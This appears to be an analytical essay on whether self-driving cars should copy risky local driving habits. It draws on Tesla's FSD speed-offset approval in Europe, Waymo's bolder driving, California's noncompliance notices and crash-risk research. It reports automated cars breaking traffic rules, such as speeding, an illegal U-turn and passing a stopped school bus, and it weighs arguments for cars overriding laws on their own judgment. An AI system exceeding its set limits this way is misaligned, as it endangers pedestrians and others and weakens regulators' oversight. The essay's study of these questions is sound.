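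Later that month, NHTSA asked Tesla for information after drivers on social media described its cars exceeding posted speed limits in Mad Max mode. The agency said the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws (Shepardson, *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode*).

NHTSA had by then opened a broader investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas equipped with FSD. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a Tesla ran a red light at a junction and then collided with other vehicles. Tesla released the new profiles in the same month, so they can explain few of these reports.

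The investigation began on October 9, 2025 as a preliminary evaluation, according to 新浪网's retrospective article *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). NHTSA can close such an evaluation without action or move to a deeper engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. A year later, the agency was also considering whether to investigate Tesla's fleet of about 1,000 Robotaxis. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that a petition had accused the vehicles of speeding in active school zones.

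A learner watching the same junctions would almost never have seen a driver run a red light, so it would have learned a firm norm against it. These violations look more like errors of perception or planning than copied habits, and observing other drivers might have helped prevent them.

Speed is different. Electrek's columnist complains that nobody wants a robot doing 50 in a 50 zone while other traffic flows at 60. A learner on that road would have inferred that most people drive at about 60, and a crowd-following car like Landolfi and Dragan's would have moved towards that speed. But neither would have learned to drive like Tesla's Mad Max mode. Tesla reposted a description of the mode as weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace", which a car can do only if most other cars are driving differently. A driving profile like this reflects one driver's preference rather than a norm, which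 would show in how drivers with different preferences behave.

### Tesla's request to keep up with European traffic

In the European Union, an authority must approve a driving system before customers can use it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains that in the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. Tesla's FSD did not comply with UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, so the company needed exemptions.

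Tesla's *Article 39*, an evidence page named after the EU's exemption clause, lists five requests. The fifth would let the car "in certain cases" drive at a speed that suits the surrounding traffic, even above the speed limit it detects. The page also describes FSD's core as a neural network that learns to imitate high-quality, safe human driving, so the car acquires its habits in training.

To support the fifth request, Tesla randomly selected 708 moments when a car in its European test fleet was driving above the detected speed limit with at least one other vehicle ahead or behind. After it excluded those in slow traffic, 680 remained. In 668 of these, or 98 percent, the Tesla was driving at or below the median speed of the vehicles around it. In the other 12, it was no faster than the fastest of those vehicles.

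This is reasonable evidence that the cars were keeping up with traffic rather than racing past it, but the result partly follows from how Tesla chose the samples. A sample needed only one other vehicle for comparison, and a car following another in the same lane can't stay faster than it for long. Both comparisons are with other traffic, so they don't measure how far the Tesla exceeded the limit. They also can't show how often it did, because Tesla selected only moments when it was over the limit.

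Another of Tesla's tests may be better evidence of imitation. On fixed routes through six European cities, a safety driver took over whenever the car was about to do something unsafe or illegal. Across 24 kinds of situation, the car's pass rates were lowest for keeping out of bus lanes and obeying stop signs, both about 93 percent. Human drivers often bend these two rules, so the network may have picked up the habit from its training data. Or it may have failed to recognise the signs and markings.

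RDW approved FSD for use in the Netherlands on April 10, 2026. The approved version had two functions that could take the car above the speed limit. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that *contextual speed* adapts the car's speed to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. *Speed offset* lets the driver permit speeds up to 50 percent above the detected limit. The car may use this extra margin when the situation seems to suit it, rather than holding the higher speed constantly as cruise control would.

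Tesla gave two reasons for the offset. The car might misread a sign and drive much too slowly, and a car that kept strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic where other drivers exceed it. Traficom accepted that the margin allows flexibility but pointed out that it also allows deliberate speeding. Since speeding is very common in Finland, the agency expected it might be very common with FSD too.

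Independent researchers also questioned the safety evidence behind the Dutch approval, calling the statistics Tesla had supplied misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). RDW replied in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it had checked Tesla's data and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. It added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had since driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands without a relevant incident. That distance is too short to reveal much about fatal crashes, which occur a few times per billion kilometres on Dutch roads. RDW also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

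Other countries could recognise the Dutch approval or wait for a vote by all member states. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Estonia recognised it despite concerns about speeding, reasoning that the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. In Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), a spokesperson for a Swedish agency expected the country to vote in favour only if Tesla removed the speeding function. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, called on governments to reject both speed functions.

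Tesla conceded most of this. On November 3, 2026, RDW approved changes that the company had requested, including a cut in the maximum offset from 50 percent to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The offset now resets to zero every time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default (凤凰网, 2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*). Germany had promised its support if Tesla capped the offset at 10 percent and renamed the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving.

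EU member states are due to vote on December 15, 2026, on whether to approve Tesla's assisted driving technology across the EU. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, once among the most vocal critics, will vote in favour. The European Commission still wants further safety changes first, according to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. If the proposal fails, the approvals already in force in about a dozen countries will lapse after six months.

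An online learner on the same roads could have checked its reading of the sign against the speed of traffic. Suppose a car reads a limit of 50 km/h but estimates a 5 percent chance that the sign says 80, and the vehicle ahead is doing 80. If 60 percent of drivers go at about that speed where the limit is 80, and 1 percent do so where it is 50, this observation raises the chance of a misreading to 76 percent.

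Now suppose the vehicle ahead is doing 58, and the car may have misread a 60 limit. If 60 percent of drivers would go about 58 under the higher limit and 40 percent would under the lower one, seeing that speed raises the chance of a misreading only from 5 percent to 7. The car should treat the driver ahead as probably speeding.

The 10 percent cap fits this reasoning poorly. It allows 55 in a 50 zone, which is ordinary speeding, but a driver whose car has misread an 80 sign as a 50 cannot use the offset to correct the mistake and would have to press the accelerator. The cap does limit how far the car exceeds the speed limit if the car or its driver overestimates how fast local traffic moves, and it works without anyone having to determine why the traffic is fast.

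### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's taxis have no driver to choose a profile, so the company decides how boldly they drive. For years they were known for letting everyone else go first. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that they have become markedly bolder. At a four-way stop with several lanes, one taxi set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Two others changed lanes at the same time in a tunnel where a local driver had never seen anyone do so.

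Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick argued that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane beside a double yellow line. The law forbids both crossing the line and obstructing traffic, but most people would drive round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

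In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, California saw a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. They put their lights on and the taxi pulled over. A Waymo operator apologised through the car's speaker and promised the company would look into it. The officers couldn't issue a ticket because California law at the time didn't let them cite a car without a driver. Bindley reports a second-hand account of another Waymo rolling through a stop, but the company says its cars are designed to stop fully.

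eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports an analysis of Waymo's data by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, covering nearly 100 million driverless miles through mid-2025. Compared with people driving on the same roads, Waymo's cars had 91 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 80 percent fewer that caused any injury. These figures are strong evidence about Waymo's driving overall, but they end before the San Bruno U-turn and most of the other incidents Bindley describes, so they probably reflect the older, more cautious style more than the new one.

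Waymo's school bus violations came from a software fault, not a copied habit. Still, a car that drove on because it wrongly determined that it was blocking the bus resembles the one in Ludwick's example, since both broke a rule to avoid obstructing others. Most people would cross a line to pass a delivery truck, but driving past a bus with its stop arm out endangers children. A car that can break rules to keep traffic moving therefore needs strict limits on which ones it can break.

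A learner would have learned some of this by watching other drivers. Near the delivery truck, it would have seen them cross the double line when the lane was blocked and hardly ever otherwise. It could have learned this exception only if one of the norms it was considering allowed crossing when the lane was blocked.

Watching other drivers would have helped less at the San Bruno junction. Few people would turn there even without a ban, so a learner would need a very long time to infer the ban from their behavior, but could read it on the sign. The police sanctioned the car itself by flashing their lights, but it could learn from this only through a later software update.

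Copying the human drivers who had already passed the stopped school bus in Austin would only have made the taxi more likely to drive on.

### Notices in California and approvals in Europe

California closed the gap the San Bruno officers had run into. Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to a driverless car's manufacturer when they see the car commit an apparent traffic violation. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. After a traffic stop, the officer tells the remote operator and leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers, or hands it to a company representative at the scene. Otherwise, the officer sends it to the company's address.

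The manufacturer must forward each notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review, which they can do if they believe the car's driving put others at risk of injury. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke the driverless permit of a company that misses either deadline. The memo doesn't set a fine for the violation itself. The department can also take other action against a company, as it did in November when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

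A notice is unusually good evidence for a learning fleet. It comes from someone who knows the law and identifies a specific car, so engineers can match it to that car's recordings. It also reaches the manufacturer, which can apply what it learns to every car.

A fleet can learn very little from the absence of a notice. Police in the Berkeley of Feest's study seldom cited drivers for rolling through stop signs, so a learner that treated every unpunished act as approved, as Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier does, would soon have classified rolling as permitted. Officers also enforce the written law rather than local custom, so a car could learn from their notices to stop at an empty junction, but not how long the driver behind expects it to stay there.

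The European rules apply earlier, before the public uses the system, and they can lead to changes in the law. Article 39 allows a manufacturer to depart from an existing requirement if it shows that its system is at least as safe as one that complies. If the EU authorises the exemption, Article 40 obliges the Commission to start adapting the requirement, in this case by proposing amendments to UN Regulation 171. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that this turns a vote on one company's product into a major policy decision, made by a committee behind closed doors. Traficom expects the adaptation to take about two years, after which all manufacturers could use the technology.

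The two systems also hold different parties responsible. In Europe, a Tesla's driver must watch the road and is responsible for the car's speed, which is why Estonia could approve a driving system that might exceed the limit. A driverless taxi has no driver to hold responsible, so California sends its notices to the manufacturer. If such a taxi learned on its own to speed with the traffic, the manufacturer would receive the notice even though none of its engineers had chosen that behavior.

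## Should an agent adopt a risky local convention?

If a driverless taxi learns that everyone in town speeds, it can use this to predict what other drivers will do, but this doesn't determine whether the taxi should speed too.

### Predicting a habit without copying it

A car can stop fully at a stop sign while expecting other drivers to roll through. At Berkeley's quiet stop signs, it would not count on a driver on the side road to stop. It would also brake early and gently, because the driver behind may expect it to roll. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025). One expert argued that cars need to understand informal rule-breaking so that they can respond to it safely.

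Predicting a convention is harder to separate from adopting it when people have to coordinate. In the Pittsburgh left, a car going straight has to wait to avoid a crash if it predicts that the oncoming driver will turn first, and by waiting it follows the custom. A car turning left has more choice, since it can recognize the custom and still wait for a gap.

### The argument from predictability

One argument for adopting local habits is that a car that drives like everyone else is easier to predict. It has three premises:

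1. Some crashes happen because drivers misjudge what others are about to do.
2. A car that follows the local habit surprises people less often.
3. Following the habit prevents more harm this way than the habit itself causes.

The first is hard to dispute. A driver who expects the car ahead to roll through a stop sign may rear-end it if it stops.

The second is plausible, and Dong and colleagues expect mixed traffic to be safer if human drivers can understand what the cars are doing. But it may not hold for a company's taxis if people have learned to expect them to follow every rule.

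The third claim is quantitative, and researchers have tested it most thoroughly for speed. If driving more slowly than everyone else were dangerous enough, a car would be safer speeding with the traffic than keeping to the limit.

### Is it dangerous to drive slower than the traffic?

In 1964, Solomon published a study comparing the speeds of about 10,000 vehicles in crashes on 600 miles of rural American highway with the average speed on the same stretches. According to Davis, Davuluri and Pei, in *Speed as a Risk Factor in Serious Run-off-Road Crashes*, the daytime crash rate was lowest for vehicles going about 10 mph faster than average and about 300 times as high for those going 30 mph slower than average. The rate also rose at very high speeds, so the graph looks like a U.

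Most of the left side of the U may come from how Solomon collected his data. The Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) points out that the speeds of crashed vehicles were estimates by police, drivers and others. The crash data also included vehicles that had slowed to turn, whereas the comparison speeds came from places away from junctions and driveways. A driver who slowed to turn and was hit from behind therefore counted as a slow driver. As Davis and colleagues note, White and Wilson showed in 1970 that plausible errors in the speed estimates could produce a similar curve even if speed had no effect on risk.

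In a later Indiana study, trained investigators went to the crashes, and sensors in the road measured traffic speeds. Turning vehicles accounted for 44 percent of the crashes. Once the researchers excluded these, the crash risk was almost the same for all vehicles within 15 mph of the average speed. Vehicles going much faster or slower crashed at about six times the average rate.

Ezra Hauer of the University of Toronto gave the U-shaped curve a theoretical basis in 1971. The slower a car goes, the more vehicles overtake it, and the faster it goes, the more it overtakes. The total number of overtakings is lowest at the median speed. If each overtaking carries some risk, driving at the median should be safest. But the Federal Highway Administration reports that in 1996, crashes between vehicles travelling in the same direction made up less than a third of all crashes and only 5 percent of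 fatal ones. Reducing overtaking can't do much to prevent the rest.

Australian researchers then ran *case-control studies*, which compare cars that crashed with cars that passed the same place without crashing. *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (Kloeden, McLean and colleagues, 1997) matched 151 cars from injury crashes around Adelaide with 604 others by location, direction, time of day and day of the week. *Travelling Speed and Risk of Crash Involvement on Rural Roads* (Kloeden, Ponte and McLean, 2001) did the same on faster country roads. *Speed, Crash Risk and Injury Severity* (Fitzharris, Corben and colleagues, 2022) studied crashes in Victoria that put a driver in hospital.

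| Study | Driving faster | Driving slower |
|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, 1997 | Risk doubles with each 5 km/h above 60 | No increase in risk |
| Rural South Australia, 2001 | More than 2 times the risk at 10 km/h above average, nearly 6 times at 20 | Lower risk |
| Victoria, 2022 | 2.1 times the risk at 10 km/h above the limit, 3 times at 15 | 0.48 times the risk at 10 km/h below the limit |

None of the three studies found that slower cars were in more danger. But the Victorian result is weaker evidence on this point than it looks. Its risk figures for driving above and below the limit are reciprocals (2.09 is 1 divided by 0.48), which is what a single exponential curve produces. Such a curve can't rise at low speeds even if the actual risk does.

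Hauer later criticised this kind of research too. *Speed and crash risk opinion* accepts the case-control method as valid but warns that other differences between drivers, or measuring the two groups' speeds in different ways, can distort the results. The Adelaide researchers reconstructed the speeds of crashed cars from physical evidence but measured the others with a laser gun. Davis and colleagues addressed the second problem by treating each reconstructed speed as a range of possible values. They analysed two sets of ten crashes in which a vehicle left the road, and again found that risk tended to rise with speed, with no sign of a U-shaped curve. The sample is small, and a slow car is more likely to be hit by another vehicle than to leave the road.

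An automated car differs from the people who usually drive fast or slowly in ways that matter here. In one American study of night-time police stops, 48 percent of drivers going more than 10 mph under the limit were drunk, compared with 9 percent of those going at least 10 mph over. Some of the danger that older studies found in slow driving therefore probably came from drunk driving. Likewise, people who speed often take other risks that a speeding automated car would not.

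In *The Magical Property of 60 km/h as a Speed Limit*, the engineer John Lambert re-examined the Adelaide data and concluded that risk still follows a U-shaped curve, rising both above and below the average speed. *Safety performance metrics for decision making* found that on main roads in Georgia, differences between faster and slower traffic were a better indicator of crash likelihood than any single speed measure. But this finding compares roads, and a road with widely varying speeds may also have more junctions and turning traffic, so it doesn't show that the slower cars on a given road are the ones at risk.

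Elvik (2019), in *A comprehensive and unified framework for analysing the effects on injuries*, used a model of Norwegian traffic to estimate the effect of making speeds more uniform without changing the average. Modelled deaths fell by about 8 percent, which Elvik attributes entirely to the fastest drivers slowing down. But the model assumes that each driver's risk rises steadily with speed, so it could not have shown a separate danger in driving slower than others.

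Elvik's figures give a rough idea of how much added risk conforming would have to offset. Each extra km/h raises a driver's risk of a crash by about 4.7 percent and the risk of a death by about 8.3 percent. Driving 15 mph (24 km/h) faster therefore triples the crash risk and raises the risk of a death almost sevenfold. Drivers in the underlying studies shared the road with faster traffic, so the estimates include cases where somebody ran into a slower car. They leave out crashes that a slow car provoked without being hit, such as a head-on collision between an impatient driver overtaking it and an oncoming vehicle.

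These estimates also come from roads where most drivers roughly kept to the limit. In Victoria, only 15 percent of drivers exceeded it by 3 km/h or more. On a road where nearly everyone drove 15 mph over, a car keeping to the limit would be unusually slow, and its risk could differ from these estimates.

Rear-end collisions should show whether human drivers have trouble with cautious automated cars. Because people also rear-end one another, a fair comparison needs the rate for human-driven cars on the same roads, as well as the severity of the injuries. Even in their more cautious years, Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers, so any extra collisions caused by their caution were too few to cancel out their other advantages, though a somewhat bolder car might have done better still.

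### What the crowd knows

Another argument for conforming is that local drivers may have information the car lacks, such as the position of a hazard its sensors have missed. Landolfi and Dragan mention a car on autopilot that ran into a truck it had failed to detect, and suggest that the car would have been safe if it had followed other drivers around the truck.

Other drivers may be reacting to a hazard the car can't detect, which is a good reason to copy a sudden swerve but a much weaker reason to copy a standing habit. Drivers who roll through the same stop sign every day are unlikely to be reacting to a hidden hazard. They may know that the side road is nearly always empty, but the car can learn that by watching it.

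Drivers also learn little about small risks from experience. Suppose a full stop at some junction leads to an injury once in 10 million crossings, and a rolling stop twice as often. Someone who drives through it twice a day for 40 years makes about 29,000 crossings and would cause, on average, 0.003 injuries by stopping fully or 0.006 by rolling. Almost nobody in town would ever notice the difference, so local drivers' agreement that rolling is safe is very weak evidence that it is.

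In *Speed and Crashes*, the road safety researcher Shinar describes returning to Washington after a few months abroad and soon driving at nearly 70 mph on a motorway with a posted limit of 55. Shinar's usual speed there had been 60. Shinar recalled research suggesting that the higher speed was riskier, but felt as safe as before and carried on "with the traffic".

### The cost of obstruction

A car that follows every rule can also delay the people behind it, who may then overtake in a dangerous place. Some experts interviewed by Suryana and colleagues made this argument about a car stuck behind a cyclist. They added that a car close behind may stress the cyclist.

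Whether these drawbacks justify breaking a rule depends on what else the car could do. It could leave the cyclist more room, pull over to let a queue pass or choose a road with two lanes. A full stop at an empty junction delays the driver behind by only a few seconds. The argument for breaking a rule is much stronger when obeying it would block the road indefinitely, as with a delivery truck parked beside a double yellow line.

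### Arguments against, and replies

*Other people bear the risk.* Passengers in a speeding taxi arrive sooner, but pedestrians share the danger without benefiting or consenting. According to a 1995 European Transport Safety Council review, 5 percent of pedestrians hit at 20 mph die, compared with 45 percent at 30 mph and 85 percent at 40 mph.

One could reply that pedestrians never agreed to the risk from cars that obey the speed limit either, and that a car holding up traffic may also endanger people. But unlike the habit of speeding, the limit was set by a public authority that has to answer for it. The reply is strongest when refusing to conform would put the same pedestrians in more danger.

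*People may endorse the rule they break.* A car that copies their driving would then copy behavior they disapprove of. Road to Zero's *Speed and Speeding*, a background paper from Victoria, reports that 85 percent of people consider driving 10 km/h over the limit in a 50 km/h zone unacceptable, and that only 17 percent accept driving 5 km/h over in a 50 or 60 km/h zone.

People may give respectable answers in surveys, so how they behave could be a better guide to what they accept. In a 1980 study that the Federal Highway Administration describes, drivers tended to see speeding as a main cause of crashes but did not think it particularly wrong to go 10 mph over the limit. Most considered 20 mph over a serious offence. A car could reasonably infer that these drivers tolerate slight speeding, but it can't learn from watching traffic what non-drivers think.

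*A fleet can entrench a habit.* Thousands of cars with the same software affect the average speed far more than one speeding driver does. Suppose the limit is 65 mph, human drivers go 75, and 40 percent of the cars are automated. If the automated cars keep to the limit, the average speed is 71. If they match the traffic, it stays at 75, and drivers who would have slowed down behind them no longer have to. By Elvik's formula, there would be about 29 percent fewer deaths if the fleet obeyed the limit, assuming that automated cars carry the same risks as human drivers.

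Evidence from whole roads supports the same conclusion. *International review confirms speed management is critical to road safety* (McCahill, 2018) summarises 11 case studies from 10 countries by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation. In every case, crashes and severe injuries increased when speeds rose and decreased when they fell.

One argument for conforming is that a company can correct a mistake across its whole fleet with one update once someone notices it, while changing how people in a town drive may take decades. But if every automated car drives like the average human driver, none of them gives human drivers a reason to change.

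*Accountability needs a public standard.* After a crash, an investigator can compare a car's speed with the posted limit. No public document records a norm that the car inferred from last week's traffic, and the car may have inferred it wrongly. The experts in Suryana and colleagues' study valued obeying the law partly because the law gives everyone a clear standard when the ethics are uncertain.

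The company could publish each norm its cars adopt, with the evidence for it, and record each time a car acts on it. This would answer much of the objection. But the company would in effect be announcing which laws its cars will break, and if it is willing to do that, it might as well ask for permission.

### What experts said about passing a cyclist

Suryana and colleagues showed their 18 experts a video of an automated car behind a cyclist who was going half as fast. The passenger had an important meeting. A solid double yellow line forbade overtaking, but the opposite lane was empty.

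Only one expert, who was also the only one with a background in the legal side of automated vehicles, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should cross the line, because staying behind would hold up traffic, frustrate people or even make the road less safe. Many who predicted that the car would stay behind did so because engineers program such cars to obey the law.

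Overall, the experts put safety first and favored following the law unless it conflicted with safety or other important aims. Suryana and colleagues propose a framework along these lines that would let cars break rules within limits and with a justification.

The interviews are better evidence of how specialists reason than of how many hold each view. Interviewers asked what would happen next, so experts who talked about what *should* happen raised it themselves. Twelve of the 18 experts were academics and six worked in industry. No regulators were interviewed, and neither was the cyclist.

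One American safety consultant thought that a car should match the prevailing speed, even above the limit, when keeping to the limit would be riskier, but should obey roundabout rules that human drivers routinely ignore. These views are consistent if conforming reduces risk in the first case but not in the second. The Australian studies suggest that keeping to the limit is the riskier choice less often than the consultant may have assumed.

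### Two middle positions

An agent could adopt a risky habit only when doing so lowers the total risk to everyone, given what other people do. This means that conforming must prevent more harm from surprise and obstruction than the habit adds.

An agent must compare the risky convention with the best lawful alternative. Braking early for a stop sign surprises the driver behind less than braking late, so M is smaller and there is less reason to roll through. Rules stricter than the law seldom need this test, since adopting one by mistake usually only causes delay.

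Estimating H and M is difficult. If rolling through a stop causes an injury once in 5 million crossings, a company would need about 50 million crossings to see ten injuries. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each meeting 100 stop signs a day, would take over five months to make that many crossings and would injure ten people in the process. A single newly arrived car could not measure the risk itself, so it would have to rely on estimates that engineers made beforehand.

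The test also takes other people's behaviour as fixed. Each car might be slightly safer at 75 mph because everyone else is doing 75, even though all of them would be safer at 65. If every car applied the test separately, none would slow down.

An agent could instead adopt a risky habit only with a regulator's consent. A regulator can consider the effect of a whole fleet, hear from people who don't drive, and publish what it has allowed. But it can't approve a habit in the seconds a car has to decide at a junction, and it may have to revise its judgment later, as the Dutch authority did with Tesla's speed margin.

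The two positions are compatible. A regulator could approve a type of exception in advance, such as crossing a double line to pass a stationary vehicle when the road ahead is clear. The company would have to show that the exception lowers total risk, and the car would only have to recognise when the exception applies. The car would be less adaptable, because it could never adopt a risky habit that nobody had foreseen.

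### Traffic at 15 mph over the limit

Suppose everyone on a motorway is doing 80 mph where the limit is 65. An automated car that sped up from 65 to 80 mph would increase its kinetic energy and braking distance by about 51 percent. The risk estimates from Australia and Norway are also strong evidence against speeding up. Under the total-risk test, the car should stay in the slowest lane at or near the limit, where faster drivers can pass it easily.

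The answer is less certain on a two-lane road, where drivers have to use the oncoming lane to overtake. Even there, the car could pull over now and then to let the queue pass. Matching the speed of traffic would be justified only if the car had no such option and evidence from similar roads showed that driving slower caused more harm.

A regulator would probably not approve driving at 80 in a 65 zone. The 10 percent margin that the Dutch authority now allows Tesla would permit 71.5. If the road is safe at 80, the authorities can raise the limit for everyone, and if it isn't, they can enforce the current one.

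### The Pittsburgh left

A car going straight loses only a few seconds by letting the first oncoming driver turn left, and it avoids a collision with someone who expects the courtesy. A driver with legal priority can usually give it up. The courtesy therefore passes the total-risk test easily and should need no special consent, as long as the car watches for drivers behind it who expect it to go.

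Turning left first is riskier, because the oncoming driver may be from out of town and set off at once, and people may be crossing the road the car is turning into. Waiting loses some time and may puzzle the other driver. The total-risk test therefore favours letting an oncoming driver turn first, but waiting when the car itself is turning left. If the oncoming driver clearly holds back, the car can turn after checking for pedestrians.

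A regulator could allow automated cars to turn left first where the custom is well established. It would need crash data that separate these turns from ordinary left turns, and it would have to decide whether to make a local courtesy official.

### A roundabout rule everyone ignores

Whether the car should copy local drivers at a roundabout depends on which rule they ignore. If nobody signals before leaving, the car should still signal. Signaling has no downside and helps anyone who is paying attention, so M is close to zero.

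If local drivers enter a roundabout without giving way to cars already on it, the self-driving car should be ready to brake when someone pulls out, but it should still give way when it enters. The driver behind may be annoyed, but pushing in would increase the risk of hitting a car already going round. This agrees with the safety consultant's view, and a regulator would have little reason to permit anything else.

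The case changes if local drivers have reversed the rule, so that those on the roundabout stop for those entering. This is now a convention, like the Pittsburgh left. A car on the roundabout that took its legal priority could hit someone relying on the local order, so it should slow down and let them in. When the car is the one entering, waiting for a driver who has already stopped could leave both cars standing, so it could creep forward and go only if the other driver stays put. If this happened every day, the company should report it to the road authority, which could repaint the junction to match what people do or start enforcing the original rule.
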